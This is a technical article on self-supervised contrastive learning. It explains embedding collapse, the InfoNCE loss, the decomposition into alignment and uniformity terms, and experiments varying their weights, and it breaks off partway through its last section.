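# Attractive and repulsive terms in self-supervised learning objectives

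## How self-supervised training works and why embeddings collapse

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. The training signal comes from the data itself. For example, a network might fill in a missing piece of an image, or recognize that two altered copies of a photograph come from the same original. Methods that use altered copies combine two effects. An attractive term draws the network's outputs for the two copies together, and a repulsive effect keeps the outputs for different photographs apart. Without the repulsion, the network tends to end up giving the same output for every input. Researchers call the closeness of the paired outputs *alignment*, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. These methods use similar attractive terms but create the repulsion in very different ways.

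### The parts of the set-up

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method that has all the usual parts. A program makes two copies of an image and alters each at random by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. Each alteration is an *augmentation*, and the two altered copies are *views*, which together form a *positive pair*. A neural network, the *encoder*, turns each view into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the *representation*. A much smaller network, the *projector*, then maps the representation to a vector of 128 numbers, the *embedding*. The loss depends only on the embeddings.

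The other images in the same batch (the set that the network processes in one training step) are the *negatives*, and the loss pushes their embeddings away. Contrastive methods treat every non-matching pair as negative, even when both images belong to the same class (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, 2023). For example, if a batch contains two different photographs of dogs, each counts as a negative for the other.

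The choice of augmentations determines what the encoder can ignore. Crops of one photograph tend to share colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a histogram of colours is enough to tell images apart. With cropping alone, a network could therefore match views by colour and learn little else, but adding colour distortion prevents this.

After training, practitioners discard the projector and keep the representation. In SimCLR, image classifiers trained on the representation were more than 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the embedding. Chen and colleagues suspect that the projector removes information about whatever the augmentations change, some of which is useful for later tasks. To test this, they added random rotations to the training augmentations and then tried to predict the rotation from each vector. They succeeded 67.6% of the time with the representation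 and 25.6% with the embedding, compared with 25% for guessing.

The standard measure of representation quality is the *linear probe*. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations using labelled images, and report accuracy on held-out images. A linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, so a high score means the representation already separates the classes.

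### A loss made only of attraction

Take two images, A and B, with views a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, and write f for the encoder and projector together. A purely attractive loss adds up the squared distances within the pairs:

$$L = \|f(a_1)-f(a_2)\|^2 + \|f(b_1)-f(b_2)\|^2$$

Suppose the untrained network puts the views of A at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the views of B at (−1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The squared distances are 0.4 and 0.8, so L = 1.2. Ideally, training would bring A's views together at one point and B's at another, which gives L = 0. But an encoder that sends all four views to a single point also gives L = 0, the lowest value a sum of squares can take. Both encoders have the same loss because no term in L compares a view of A with a view of B.

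The useless solution is also easy to reach. Halving every embedding cuts L from 1.2 to 0.3 whatever the images show, so gradient descent can lower L by shrinking the embeddings without learning anything about the images. Setting the last layer's weights to zero reduces L to 0.

This outcome, in which all inputs receive the same embedding, is called *complete collapse*. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) warned in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* that minimizing distance over similar pairs alone "will usually lead to a collapsed solution". Fixing the length of every embedding at one prevents shrinking, but the embeddings can still collapse by all pointing in the same direction.

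*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) demonstrated this collapse in an experiment. Its method, SimSiam, scores a pair of embeddings by their negative cosine similarity, which has a minimum of −1. It also uses a *stop-gradient*, meaning that each update treats one of the two embeddings as a constant. Removing only the stop-gradient made the loss quickly reach −1 and reduced accuracy on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) from 67.7% to 0.1%, the rate of guessing.

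### Collapse to a subspace

Embeddings can also fail less visibly through *dimensional collapse*, in which they occupy only a subspace of the available dimensions. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using an embedding of only two numbers so that it could be plotted. Under attraction alone, the embeddings shrank to a point and the linear probe reached 28.56% accuracy. Adding batch normalization, a layer that rescales each coordinate to have variance one across the batch, kept them from shrinking to a point and raised accuracy to 69.52%. But the points now lay along a line, so one coordinate was redundant. Removing the correlation between the two coordinates raised accuracy to 72.45%.

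That last gain was small, as one might expect with only two coordinates to decorrelate. With 128 coordinates, the gap was much wider: 35.44% for attraction alone, 70.85% with standardized variance, and 84.41% with decorrelation as well. The training loss rose in the same order, from 0.00 to 7.01 to 39.04, so the best encoder had the highest loss.

A plot is no help with 128 coordinates. The usual tool there is the *covariance matrix* C of the embeddings. Write z_nj for coordinate j of the n-th of N embeddings, and m_j for the average of that coordinate over all of them. The entry of C for coordinates j and k is then

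$$C_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(z_{nj}-m_j\right)\left(z_{nk}-m_k\right)$$

The diagonal entries of C are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. The *singular values* of C are the variances along perpendicular directions fitted to the cloud of points, rather than along the original axes. If a singular value is zero, the embeddings do not vary in the corresponding direction.

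Four embeddings, two at (1, 1) and two at (−1, −1), lie on a line. Each coordinate has variance 1, but every entry of the covariance matrix C is also 1, so its singular values are 2 and 0. If the four points are instead at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), C is the identity matrix and both singular values are 1. Under complete collapse, all the singular values are 0. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) applied this test and found lost dimensions even in SimCLR. They attribute the loss to strong augmentation and to the training dynamics of deep networks.

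There are four main ways to prevent collapse:

- Contrastive methods such as SimCLR use negatives, and their loss rises when the embeddings of different items come close.
- Barlow Twins and VICReg do without negatives and instead penalize correlation between the coordinates of the embedding, so that each coordinate has to carry something of its own.
- BYOL and SimSiam attach a small extra network, the *predictor*, to one branch and let no gradient through the other; in BYOL, according to *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), the representation collapses if either the predictor or the slowly updated copy of the encoder that provides its targets is missing.
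- Other methods prescribe a target distribution for the embeddings as a whole, as Bojanowski and Joulin did in 2017 by matching images to points sampled uniformly on a sphere.

### InfoNCE, term by term

Most contrastive methods use a loss called InfoNCE. It treats training as a multiple-choice question: given one view, the *anchor*, which of several candidates is the other view of the same image? He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, use a form equivalent to

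$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z\cdot n_j/\tau}}$$

Here z is the embedding of the anchor, z⁺ the embedding of its positive, and n₁, …, n_K the embeddings of K negatives. The dot product of two embeddings measures their similarity. The *softmax* exponentiates the anchor's similarity to each of the K + 1 candidates, including the positive, and divides by their sum to give shares that add up to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the positive's share. Minimizing it pulls z toward z⁺ through the numerator and pushes z away from the negatives through their terms in the denominator.

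Before taking dot products, these methods divide each embedding by its length, which places it on the *unit hypersphere*, the set of all vectors of length one. The dot product is then the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and lies between −1 and 1. Without this step, a network could make the softmax arbitrarily sharp just by lengthening its vectors, as Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Chen and colleagues found that their best unnormalized model picked out the positive more often than their best normalized one but scored lower on the linear probe, 57.2% against 64.4%.

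The *temperature* τ is a positive number, which He and colleagues set to 0.07 in their experiments. Dividing the similarities by a small τ magnifies their differences, so the nearest candidates dominate the sum.

In one example, the anchor is at (1, 0) on the unit circle, the positive is at (0.8, 0.6), the two negatives are at (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1), and τ = 0.5.

| Candidate | Similarity | Similarity / τ | Exponential | Share |
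|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.534 |
| Near negative | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.358 |
| Far negative | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.108 |

The loss is −log 0.534, or about 0.63, using the natural logarithm. The shares also determine the forces on the anchor. In the gradient that Chen and colleagues derive, the pull toward the positive is proportional to 1 − 0.534 = 0.466, and the pushes away from the negatives are proportional to 0.358 and 0.108. The two pushes add up to the pull, and most of the push comes from the near negative.

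If the encoder collapses, all the similarities become 1, each of the three candidates gets a share of one third, and the loss rises to log 3, about 1.10. With K negatives the loss is log(K + 1), so the constant encoder, which was a perfect solution under attraction alone, now does no better than guessing at random.

Suppose each of three images serves as the anchor in turn, with the other two as negatives, and the two views of each image have the same embedding. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.095, when the three embeddings are evenly spaced around a circle, 120 degrees apart.

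### From signatures to SimCLR

Twin networks of this kind go back to the early 1990s. Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994), in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, trained two networks with identical weights to detect forged signatures, with a target cosine of 1 for two genuine signatures and of −0.9 or −1 for a genuine one and a forgery. In one version half of the 76 outputs proved redundant, which in hindsight looks like dimensional collapse. In the 2006 loss of Hadsell and colleagues, similar pairs attract at any distance, while dissimilar pairs repel only until they are a set margin apart. Hadsell and colleagues compared the two cases to two kinds of spring. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named InfoNCE and used it on speech, images and text, with one positive among N samples but without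 the normalization or the temperature. Balestriero and colleagues credit those two features to separate work by Wu and colleagues from the same year. To supply enough negatives, the momentum-contrast method (MoCo) of He and colleagues (2019) kept embeddings from earlier batches in a queue, so that the number of negatives no longer depended on the batch size. SimCLR dropped the queue and enlarged the batch instead, up to 8,192 images, which gives each positive pair 16,382 negatives. With a standard ResNet-50 encoder it reached 69.3% on the ImageNet linear probe, against 60.6% for MoCo, and a version four times as wide reached 76.5%, matching a standard ResNet-50 trained on labels.

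It was less clear why the loss worked so well. Van den Oord and colleagues had justified it through mutual information, a measure of how much one member of a positive pair reveals about the other. Minimizing InfoNCE raises a lower bound on mutual information, and the bound gets tighter as the number of samples grows. By 2020, experiments had cast doubt on this explanation. Wang and Isola cite some in which a tighter bound led to worse representations, and they instead studied where on the hypersphere the loss puts the embeddings.

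## The contrastive loss as an alignment term plus a uniformity term

Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE approaches the sum of two simpler terms, alignment and uniformity. The alignment term depends only on positive pairs and is lowest when the embeddings in each pair coincide. The uniformity term depends only on how all the embeddings are distributed on the hypersphere and is lowest when they cover it evenly.

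### Splitting the loss

Let x and y be two views of the same image, and let x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻ be M negatives drawn at random from the data (M is the number called K above). The function f stands for the encoder, the projector and the normalization together, so f(x) has length one. Averaged over all positive pairs and all draws of negatives, the loss is

$$L_M = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^T f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^T f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x_i^-)^T f(x)/\tau}}\right]$$

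The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of two logarithms, and the logarithm of the numerator is just f(x)ᵀf(y)/τ. This gives

$$L_M = -\frac{1}{\tau}\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^T f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(e^{f(x)^T f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x_i^-)^T f(x)/\tau}\right)\right]$$

Every extra negative adds a positive amount to the sum, so the second part grows without limit as M does. Subtracting log M cancels this growth. It has no effect on training, because log M is the same for every encoder. Inside the logarithm, the subtraction divides everything by M:

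$$L_M - \log M = -\frac{1}{\tau}\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^T f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(\frac{e^{f(x)^T f(y)/\tau}}{M}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x_i^-)^T f(x)/\tau}\right)\right]$$

Now let M grow. A dot product of unit vectors is at most 1, so the positive's contribution inside the logarithm is at most e^{1/τ}/M and disappears. What remains is an average over M random negatives, and by the law of large numbers it approaches the average over all the data:

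$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\left(L_M-\log M\right) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^T f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[e^{f(x^-)^T f(x)/\tau}\right]\right]$$

For the collapsed encoder, all dot products are 1, so the two terms are −1/τ and 1/τ and add up to 0. This agrees with its loss of log(M + 1), since log(M + 1) − log M approaches 0 as M grows. An encoder with perfectly aligned pairs and perfectly even coverage has a much lower limit, about −1.98 in 128 dimensions with τ = 0.5.

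### What minimizes each term

For unit vectors, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2uᵀv, so a larger dot product means a smaller distance. The first term therefore reaches its minimum of −1/τ exactly when both views of every pair have the same embedding. Wang and Isola call this *perfect alignment*.

The second term's inner expectation measures how crowded the sphere is around f(x), since nearby embeddings contribute most. Wang and Isola show that at a minimum the crowding must be the same at every embedding. The average of its logarithm then equals the logarithm of its average, so the problem reduces to minimizing the average of exp(uᵀv/τ) over all pairs of embeddings u and v. Only the uniform distribution does this, by a known theorem about energies on spheres. If an encoder can produce that distribution (*perfect uniformity*), it minimizes the second term.

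### How fast the limit arrives

Wang and Isola bounded the gap between the finite loss and its limit by O(1/√M). Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, improved this to O(1/M). The sampling error in an average of M negatives shrinks only as 1/√M, but its mean is zero, so its first-order effect on the loss cancels in expectation. The curvature of the logarithm leaves a remainder of order 1/M.

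The constants in Whiteley's bound matter more than its rate. One side of the bound is (e^{2/τ} − 1)²/(8M). At τ = 0.5 this is about 359/M, or 0.02 with the 16,382 negatives of SimCLR's largest batches. At τ = 0.07, the value He and colleagues used, the bound is too large to be useful for any practical M. The bound is loose when M is small. But for a close variant of InfoNCE that leaves the positive out of the denominator, Whiteley constructs an example in which the error at large M does grow exponentially in 1/τ. At low temperatures, then, the limit may be a poor approximation to the loss a network actually minimizes.

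Because training follows the gradient, closeness in value would be of little use if the gradients differed. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* that the gradient converges as well. According to *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026), the optimal parameters with k candidates differ from those of the limiting objective by O(1/k), provided the limiting objective curves strongly enough around its optimum.

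### Two metrics and four points on a circle

Wang and Isola turned the two properties into quantities that are easy to compute, and that a network can also train on directly. The *alignment loss* is the average distance between the embeddings of a positive pair, raised to a power α:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}\right]$$

With the usual choice of α = 2, it equals 2 − 2E[f(x)ᵀf(y)], which is the first term of the limit up to scaling and a constant. The *uniformity loss* takes two independent inputs x and y, which are no longer a positive pair:

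$$L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}\right]$$

The quantity inside the expectation is the *Gaussian potential*. It is 1 when two embeddings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by t, which is usually 2. Lower values are better for both losses.

Suppose four images each have one embedding on the unit circle. In the first arrangement, the points are 90 degrees apart. In the second, two points coincide at one end of a diameter and the other two coincide at the opposite end. In the third, all four coincide. The averages below cover all 16 ordered pairs, including each point paired with itself, and use t = 2.

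| Arrangement | Average dot product | Average potential | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spacing | 0 | 0.259 | −1.35 |
| Two antipodal clusters | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| One point | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With equal spacing, each point is at squared distance 0 from itself, 2 from its two neighbours and 4 from the opposite point, so the average potential is (1 + 2e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸)/4. With two clusters it is (2 + 2e⁻⁸)/4.

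The average dot product is the same for the first two arrangements, even though the second merges the four images into two groups. This is because the average dot product over all pairs equals the squared length of the mean embedding, which is 0 for every arrangement centred on the origin. The average squared distance has the same flaw. A repulsive term built on either average would not break up the two opposite clusters, because the opposite pairs exactly offset the coincident ones.

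With the Gaussian potential, moving an already distant pair further apart cannot offset a pair that coincides, because the move barely lowers the average potential. At t = 2, a coincident pair contributes 1, a pair at right angles 0.018 and an opposite pair 0.0003. The uniform distribution is the only one that minimizes the average potential, and the minimizing arrangements of N points approach it as N grows.

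Other potentials share these properties, but the Gaussian is already present in InfoNCE. Since uᵀv = 1 − ‖u − v‖²/2, exp(uᵀv/τ) is a Gaussian potential with t = 1/(2τ), multiplied by a constant. A t of 2 therefore corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. The limit of InfoNCE averages the logarithm of the crowding at each embedding, while the uniformity loss averages the crowding first and then takes the logarithm. Both have the same minimizer. Taking the logarithm before any averaging would cancel the exponential and leave the average dot product, which is the same for the first two arrangements.

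### How low the uniformity loss can go

Wang and Isola also worked out the range of the uniformity loss. Its maximum is 0, for a collapsed encoder. Its minimum depends on the number of dimensions m of the embedding, and at t = 2 it is

$$-4+\log\left(1+\frac{4}{m/2}+\frac{4^2}{2\,(m/2)(m/2+1)}+\cdots\right)$$

When m is large, only the first fraction matters, and the minimum is about −4 + 8/m. In 128 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, it is −3.94. The minimum is close to −4 because random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their squared distance is close to 2 and their potential is close to e⁻⁴. On a circle, vectors have much less room to spread out, and the minimum is −1.58.

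The scale is logarithmic, so a 128-dimensional encoder with a uniformity loss of −3.5 has an average potential about 1.5 times the minimum. The metric is also quite insensitive to dimensional collapse. Embeddings spread evenly over 64 of the 128 dimensions would still have a loss of −3.88.

In practice, researchers usually estimate the loss from a batch and leave out the pairs of a point with itself. The estimate can then fall below the loss's minimum. For the four equally spaced points, it is −4.40 without self-pairs instead of −1.35. The effect fades as batches grow. With 768 embeddings in 128 dimensions, the estimate cannot go below −4.01.

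### Uniformity as entropy

The inner expectation in the second term of the limit is, up to a constant factor, an estimate of how densely the embeddings fill each part of the sphere. This estimate is the average of smooth bumps, one centered on each embedding in the dataset, with a width set by τ. The second term is therefore an average log density, which is the negative of an *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Minimizing the second term thus maximizes one of several possible estimates of the entropy of the embeddings.

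This makes it possible to see where the older explanation, in terms of mutual information, goes wrong. The mutual information between the embeddings of two views is

$$I(f(x);f(y)) = H(f(x)) - H(f(x)\mid f(y))$$

where H(f(x)) is the entropy of an embedding and H(f(x) | f(y)) is the uncertainty about it that remains once the other view's embedding is known. Uniformity raises the first quantity. Alignment reduces the second, but it requires more than that. Suppose that each positive pair has one colour view and one grey view, and that an encoder puts the grey view exactly opposite the colour view on the sphere. Either embedding then determines the other, so the mutual information is as high as if they coincided. Yet the pair is as far apart as two points on a sphere can be, and a classifier that relies on distances would do badly. Mutual information ignores where the embeddings are, whereas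 the contrastive loss depends on it directly.

Cai and colleagues take the entropy view further and dispute the picture of two opposing forces. They fix a function U that gives, for each point on the sphere, how poorly positive pairs align there, and then look for the distribution of embeddings ρ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int U\rho - H(\rho)$$

The only solution is proportional to e^{−U/τ}, the same form as the distribution of particles in thermal equilibrium. At low temperatures, nearly all the embeddings lie where alignment is good, and entropy only spreads them out within that region. On this account, uniformity selects among equally well-aligned solutions. The argument holds only if U stays fixed, but during training every change to the encoder also changes U.

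### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives the minimum of each term separately. A collapsed encoder is perfectly aligned, so it minimizes the alignment term. An encoder that scattered the two views of each image independently and uniformly over the sphere would minimize the uniformity term. An encoder that is both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform would minimize the sum, but such an encoder may not exist.

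With a finite dataset, no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. Perfect alignment sends all the views of an image to a single point, so N images occupy at most N points, and a finite set of points cannot cover a sphere uniformly. With four images on a circle, a perfectly aligned encoder can reach a uniformity loss of −1.35 at best, while a uniform distribution gives −1.58. To get closer to −1.58, the encoder would have to spread the views of each image along an arc, which worsens alignment.

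How much this matters depends on the temperature. Two random draws from 50,000 images pick the same image once in 50,000 times, and under perfect alignment these coincidences add 0.00002 to the average potential. In 128 dimensions at t = 2, that is negligible, because a uniform distribution has an average potential of 0.0195. At τ = 0.07, which corresponds to a t of about 7.1, the uniform average is about 0.0000014, and the coincidences add more than ten times that amount. Methods such as SimCLR avoid most of this conflict by drawing their negatives only from other images.

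Whiteley gives another account of what the sum favours when its two parts cannot both reach their minimum at once. For a given image, the augmentations define one probability distribution over possible positives. The softmax of the embedding similarities defines another, over the items that a randomized similarity search would return. The limit of InfoNCE is the cross-entropy between the two, so minimizing it makes the search return the items that the augmentations define as similar. The result does not require Wang and Isola's assumption that positives and negatives have the same distribution, which Whiteley considers unrealistic.

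### Why the number of negatives matters

In the limit of infinitely many negatives, the repulsion depends on the whole dataset, but a training step only has the negatives in its batch or queue. Wang and Isola proved that if a perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform encoder exists, it minimizes the loss even with a single negative (M = 1). Real datasets do not allow such an encoder, so the result gives little information about the solutions that networks reach.

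*Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* (Koromilas, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2024) studies the finite case. For a single batch of at most d + 1 images in d dimensions, the loss is lowest when the views of each image are perfectly aligned and the embeddings of different images are equally far apart, forming a regular simplex. The three embeddings at 120 degrees in the previous section are an example. But training minimizes the average loss over many batches, and nobody knows the exact minimum of that average for InfoNCE. InfoNCE's repulsive term still contains the positive pair, which drops out only in the limit, so the two terms interfere. Changing the batch size also changes the objective, because the expected logarithm of an average depends on the number of samples averaged.

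Removing the logarithm solves this last problem, because the average potential over a small batch is noisy but has the same expected value as over a large one. Koromilas and colleagues tested losses of this kind, along with a version of InfoNCE that removes the positive from the denominator, on four image datasets with batches of 32 to 256. Both kinds of loss had higher median accuracy than SimCLR, particularly with small batches. Larger batches still tended to help every method, as one would expect if gradient noise is part of the problem.

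### IConE: repulsion without a batch

Large batches are impossible in some fields. A single three-dimensional medical scan can fill a graphics card's memory, leaving room for only one or two per batch. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *IConE*, therefore moved the repulsion out of the batch. Their method keeps a table with one trainable vector, or *anchor*, for each item in the dataset, and adds up three losses:

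- The first pulls the views of an item toward each other.
- The second pulls each view and its item's anchor together.
- The third pushes the anchors apart, by penalizing the squared cosine of every pair of anchors less than 90 degrees apart.

The encoder receives only attractive gradients, from the first two losses. All the repulsion acts on the table, which covers the whole dataset at every step, even when the batch contains a single item. N items can occupy only N points, and IConE in effect optimizes how well those points are spread. Bojanowski and Joulin had also matched images to points on a sphere, but sampled the points in advance, whereas IConE's anchors move during training. IConE uses no temperature or projector.

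Almpanakis and Kreshuk tested what each loss contributes using 1,750 synthetic points in five overlapping classes, embedded on a circle. The full method had a uniformity loss of −1.39, fairly close to the minimum of −1.58, and a linear probe accuracy of 87.9%. Without the repulsion between anchors, the uniformity loss rose to −1.00 and accuracy fell to 59.6%. Without the link between views and anchors, only the attraction between views affected the encoder, and it collapsed completely, with a uniformity loss of 0. Removing the attraction between views barely changed uniformity, but accuracy fell to 72.8%.

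The main tests used seven sets of two-dimensional medical images, with 500 to 5,000 images each, and six sets of three-dimensional scans. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 64. Accuracy was averaged over classes, so rare and common classes counted equally. In one series of runs on the two-dimensional images, IConE reached 73.4% with a batch size of 1 and between 74.7% and 76.1% with batch sizes from 2 to 32. SimCLR cannot run with a batch size of 1, since there are no negatives, and it matched IConE only at 64. VICReg was more accurate than IConE from a batch size of 16 upward, but its accuracy fell sharply at smaller sizes. On the three-dimensional scans, IConE was the most accurate method at every batch size. IConE was similarly stable in a small test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

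These datasets are small, and the method's most demanding computation grows with the square of their size because the third loss compares every pair of anchors. With a batch size of 4, peak memory was 2.2 GB for 5,000 items but 637 GB for 100,000. Replacing the pairwise comparison with a penalty on the variances and covariances of the table's coordinates reduced the 637 GB to 1.7 GB, with about the same accuracy in the medical tests. Almpanakis and Kreshuk acknowledge that standard methods may still be better where very large batches are feasible.

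## Varying the weight of each term in 523 trained encoders

The theorem does not specify how much weight each term needs to produce a useful encoder. Wang and Isola investigated this by training 523 encoders on four datasets. Each encoder was trained to minimize a weighted sum of up to three losses: InfoNCE, the alignment loss and the uniformity loss.

### The encoders and their tests

| Dataset | Encoders | Positive pair | Network | Test |
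|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 306 | Two augmentations | Based on AlexNet, an early image classifier | Classifying images |
| NYU-Depth-V2 (indoor scenes) | 64 | Two augmentations | Convolutional network | Predicting the distance to each point |
| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 45 | Two augmentations | ResNet-50, trained with MoCo | Classifying images |
| BookCorpus (sentences from books) | 108 | Neighbouring sentences | Two recurrent networks | Classifying reviews as positive or negative |

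Besides the weights, Wang and Isola varied the temperature, the exponent α, the parameter t, the batch size, the embedding dimension and the length of training. They then froze each encoder, trained a small predictor on its outputs, and computed the alignment and uniformity losses on held-out data. The STL-10 encoders have no projector, so their linear probe takes the embedding itself as input. Another probe takes the output of an earlier layer, fc7.

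The encoders with low values of both losses performed well on all four datasets, even ImageNet-100 and BookCorpus, where the training methods differ from plain InfoNCE.

### Changing the balance

The effect of the weights is easiest to see in the STL-10 encoders trained with only the alignment and uniformity losses. In the runs below, the uniformity loss has a weight of 1, α and t are both 2, the batch size is 768, and the embedding has 128 dimensions.

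| Weight of the alignment loss | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.50% |
| 0.0025 | 36.28% |
| 0.025 | 57.89% |
| 0.25 | 76.83% |
| 0.4 | 79.36% |
| 0.75 | 80.89% |
| 1 | 80.76% |
| 1.25 | 80.84% |

Without the alignment loss, nothing brings the two views of an image together, and accuracy is about twice the 10% expected from guessing. Giving the loss a weight of 0.025 nearly triples accuracy. Accuracy hardly changes for weights between 0.75 and 1.25.

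Much larger weights reduce accuracy again, so the full curve is an inverted U. At the largest weights, the encoder collapses completely. Wang and Isola found that accuracy stayed fairly high and was not sensitive to the exact weights as long as the alignment loss had less than about four times the weight of the uniformity loss. They also found that weightings that improved one of the two metrics tended to worsen the other.

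A short calculation suggests why there is a threshold. Let a and u be the weights of the alignment and uniformity losses. Let D₊ be the average squared distance between the embeddings of a positive pair, and D the average squared distance between two random embeddings. Near collapse all distances are tiny, so the Gaussian potential is approximately one minus t times the squared distance, and the uniformity loss is approximately −tD. The total loss is then

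$$L \approx a\,D_{+} - u\,t\,D$$

A collapsed encoder has L = 0. Spreading the embeddings out slightly gives a lower loss only if

$$\frac{D_{+}}{D} < \frac{u\,t}{a}$$

With equal weights and t = 2, the right-hand side is 2. Even an encoder that scatters views at random satisfies the condition, because its D₊/D is 1. If a is four times u, the right-hand side is 1/2. The encoder can then avoid collapse only if the squared distance between views of the same image is less than half that between two random views. An untrained network may not meet this condition when the augmentations are strong.

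On this account, the threshold of four depends on t and the augmentations. The best text encoder without InfoNCE had weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9, but its t was 5. It also summed the uniformity losses of its two networks instead of averaging them, which makes the effective ratio 4.5. On ImageNet-100, the best ratio was 3, with t = 3. The effective ratio did not exceed t in any of the best runs with these two losses. When the ratio is below t, even random spreading lowers the loss of a nearly collapsed encoder.

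### Very small batches

The uniformity loss also needs enough embeddings to compare in each batch. With an alignment weight of 1.25, STL-10 accuracy was 19.31% for batches of two images, 53.96% for four, 73.93% for sixteen and 80.84% for 768.

A batch of two images contains only one pair to push apart in each set of views, so the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves a squared distance. The average squared distance is the same for an even spread and for two opposite clusters, as in the four-point example. Two clusters would limit a classifier to 20% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The observed accuracy of 19.31% is consistent with such clusters, although other poor arrangements could also produce it.

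### Improving one property at a time

A plot of many encoders can only show a correlation. For a more direct test, Wang and Isola took an STL-10 encoder trained with InfoNCE at τ = 2.5, a temperature that is far too high, and trained it further on different combinations of the two losses. In the main set of runs, InfoNCE reached 65.33% at this temperature and 80.46% at its best temperature.

Further training on the uniformity loss alone spread the embeddings out but also moved positive pairs apart, and accuracy fell. Training on the alignment loss alone brought positive pairs together but made the embeddings less uniform, and accuracy also fell. Training on both losses steadily raised accuracy.

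Wang and Isola conclude that alignment and uniformity causally affect performance. Their experiment supports this within its setting, because the runs shared a starting point and differed in their objective. But changing the objective changes the whole network, including properties that neither metric captures, so the experiment is better evidence of how training on the two losses affects performance than of how the metrics' values affect it.

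Other STL-10 runs support the same conclusion. InfoNCE alone at τ = 0.5 gave 76.66%. Adding the alignment loss with a weight of 1 lowered this to 73.54%, while adding the uniformity loss with the same weight raised it to 81.06%. InfoNCE evidently provided too little repulsion at that temperature.

### Comparison with InfoNCE

If InfoNCE works by optimizing alignment and uniformity, training on those two losses directly should work about as well. The table compares the best encoders of each kind.

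| Test | InfoNCE | Alignment and uniformity losses |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| NYU-Depth-V2, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| ImageNet-100, accuracy | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Movie reviews, accuracy | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Customer reviews, accuracy | 83.86% | 80.95% |

The full ImageNet result comes from an additional run with MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo, using the term weights that worked best on ImageNet-100.

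Only the ImageNet-100 result is a clear win for the two separate losses. On ImageNet, the InfoNCE figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the figure for the separate losses comes from a single run. On NYU-Depth-V2, the order reverses when the depth predictor uses an earlier layer, with an error of 0.7575 for InfoNCE and 0.7592 for the separate losses.

The STL-10 difference of 0.69 points could also be due to chance, since two runs in the appendix with identical settings (InfoNCE at τ = 0.5 plus the uniformity loss) scored 80.30% and 81.06%. The search was also uneven, covering about twenty temperatures for InfoNCE and more than thirty weightings of the separate losses. However, Wang and Isola chose the winners by cross-validation on the training images rather than by their validation scores, which avoided a common source of bias.

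InfoNCE's accuracy also depended heavily on its temperature. On STL-10 it was 68.14% at τ = 0.005, 75.46% at 0.07, 80.46% at 0.19 and 55.75% at 5. Leaving the temperature untuned would therefore have made the separate losses look far better against InfoNCE than they are.

Wang and Isola suggest that the separate losses do better because InfoNCE matches them only in the limit of infinitely many negatives. If so, their advantage should shrink as batches grow. At τ = 0.5, InfoNCE trailed equally weighted alignment and uniformity losses by 5.1 points with a batch size of 16 and by 4.1 points with 768. The gap did shrink, but most of the gap at 768 comes from the temperature, since tuning it raises InfoNCE from 76.66% to 80.46%.

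### Why the text result went the other way

InfoNCE was about three to four points better on both review tasks. Wang and Isola do not explain this, but the text experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions in two ways.

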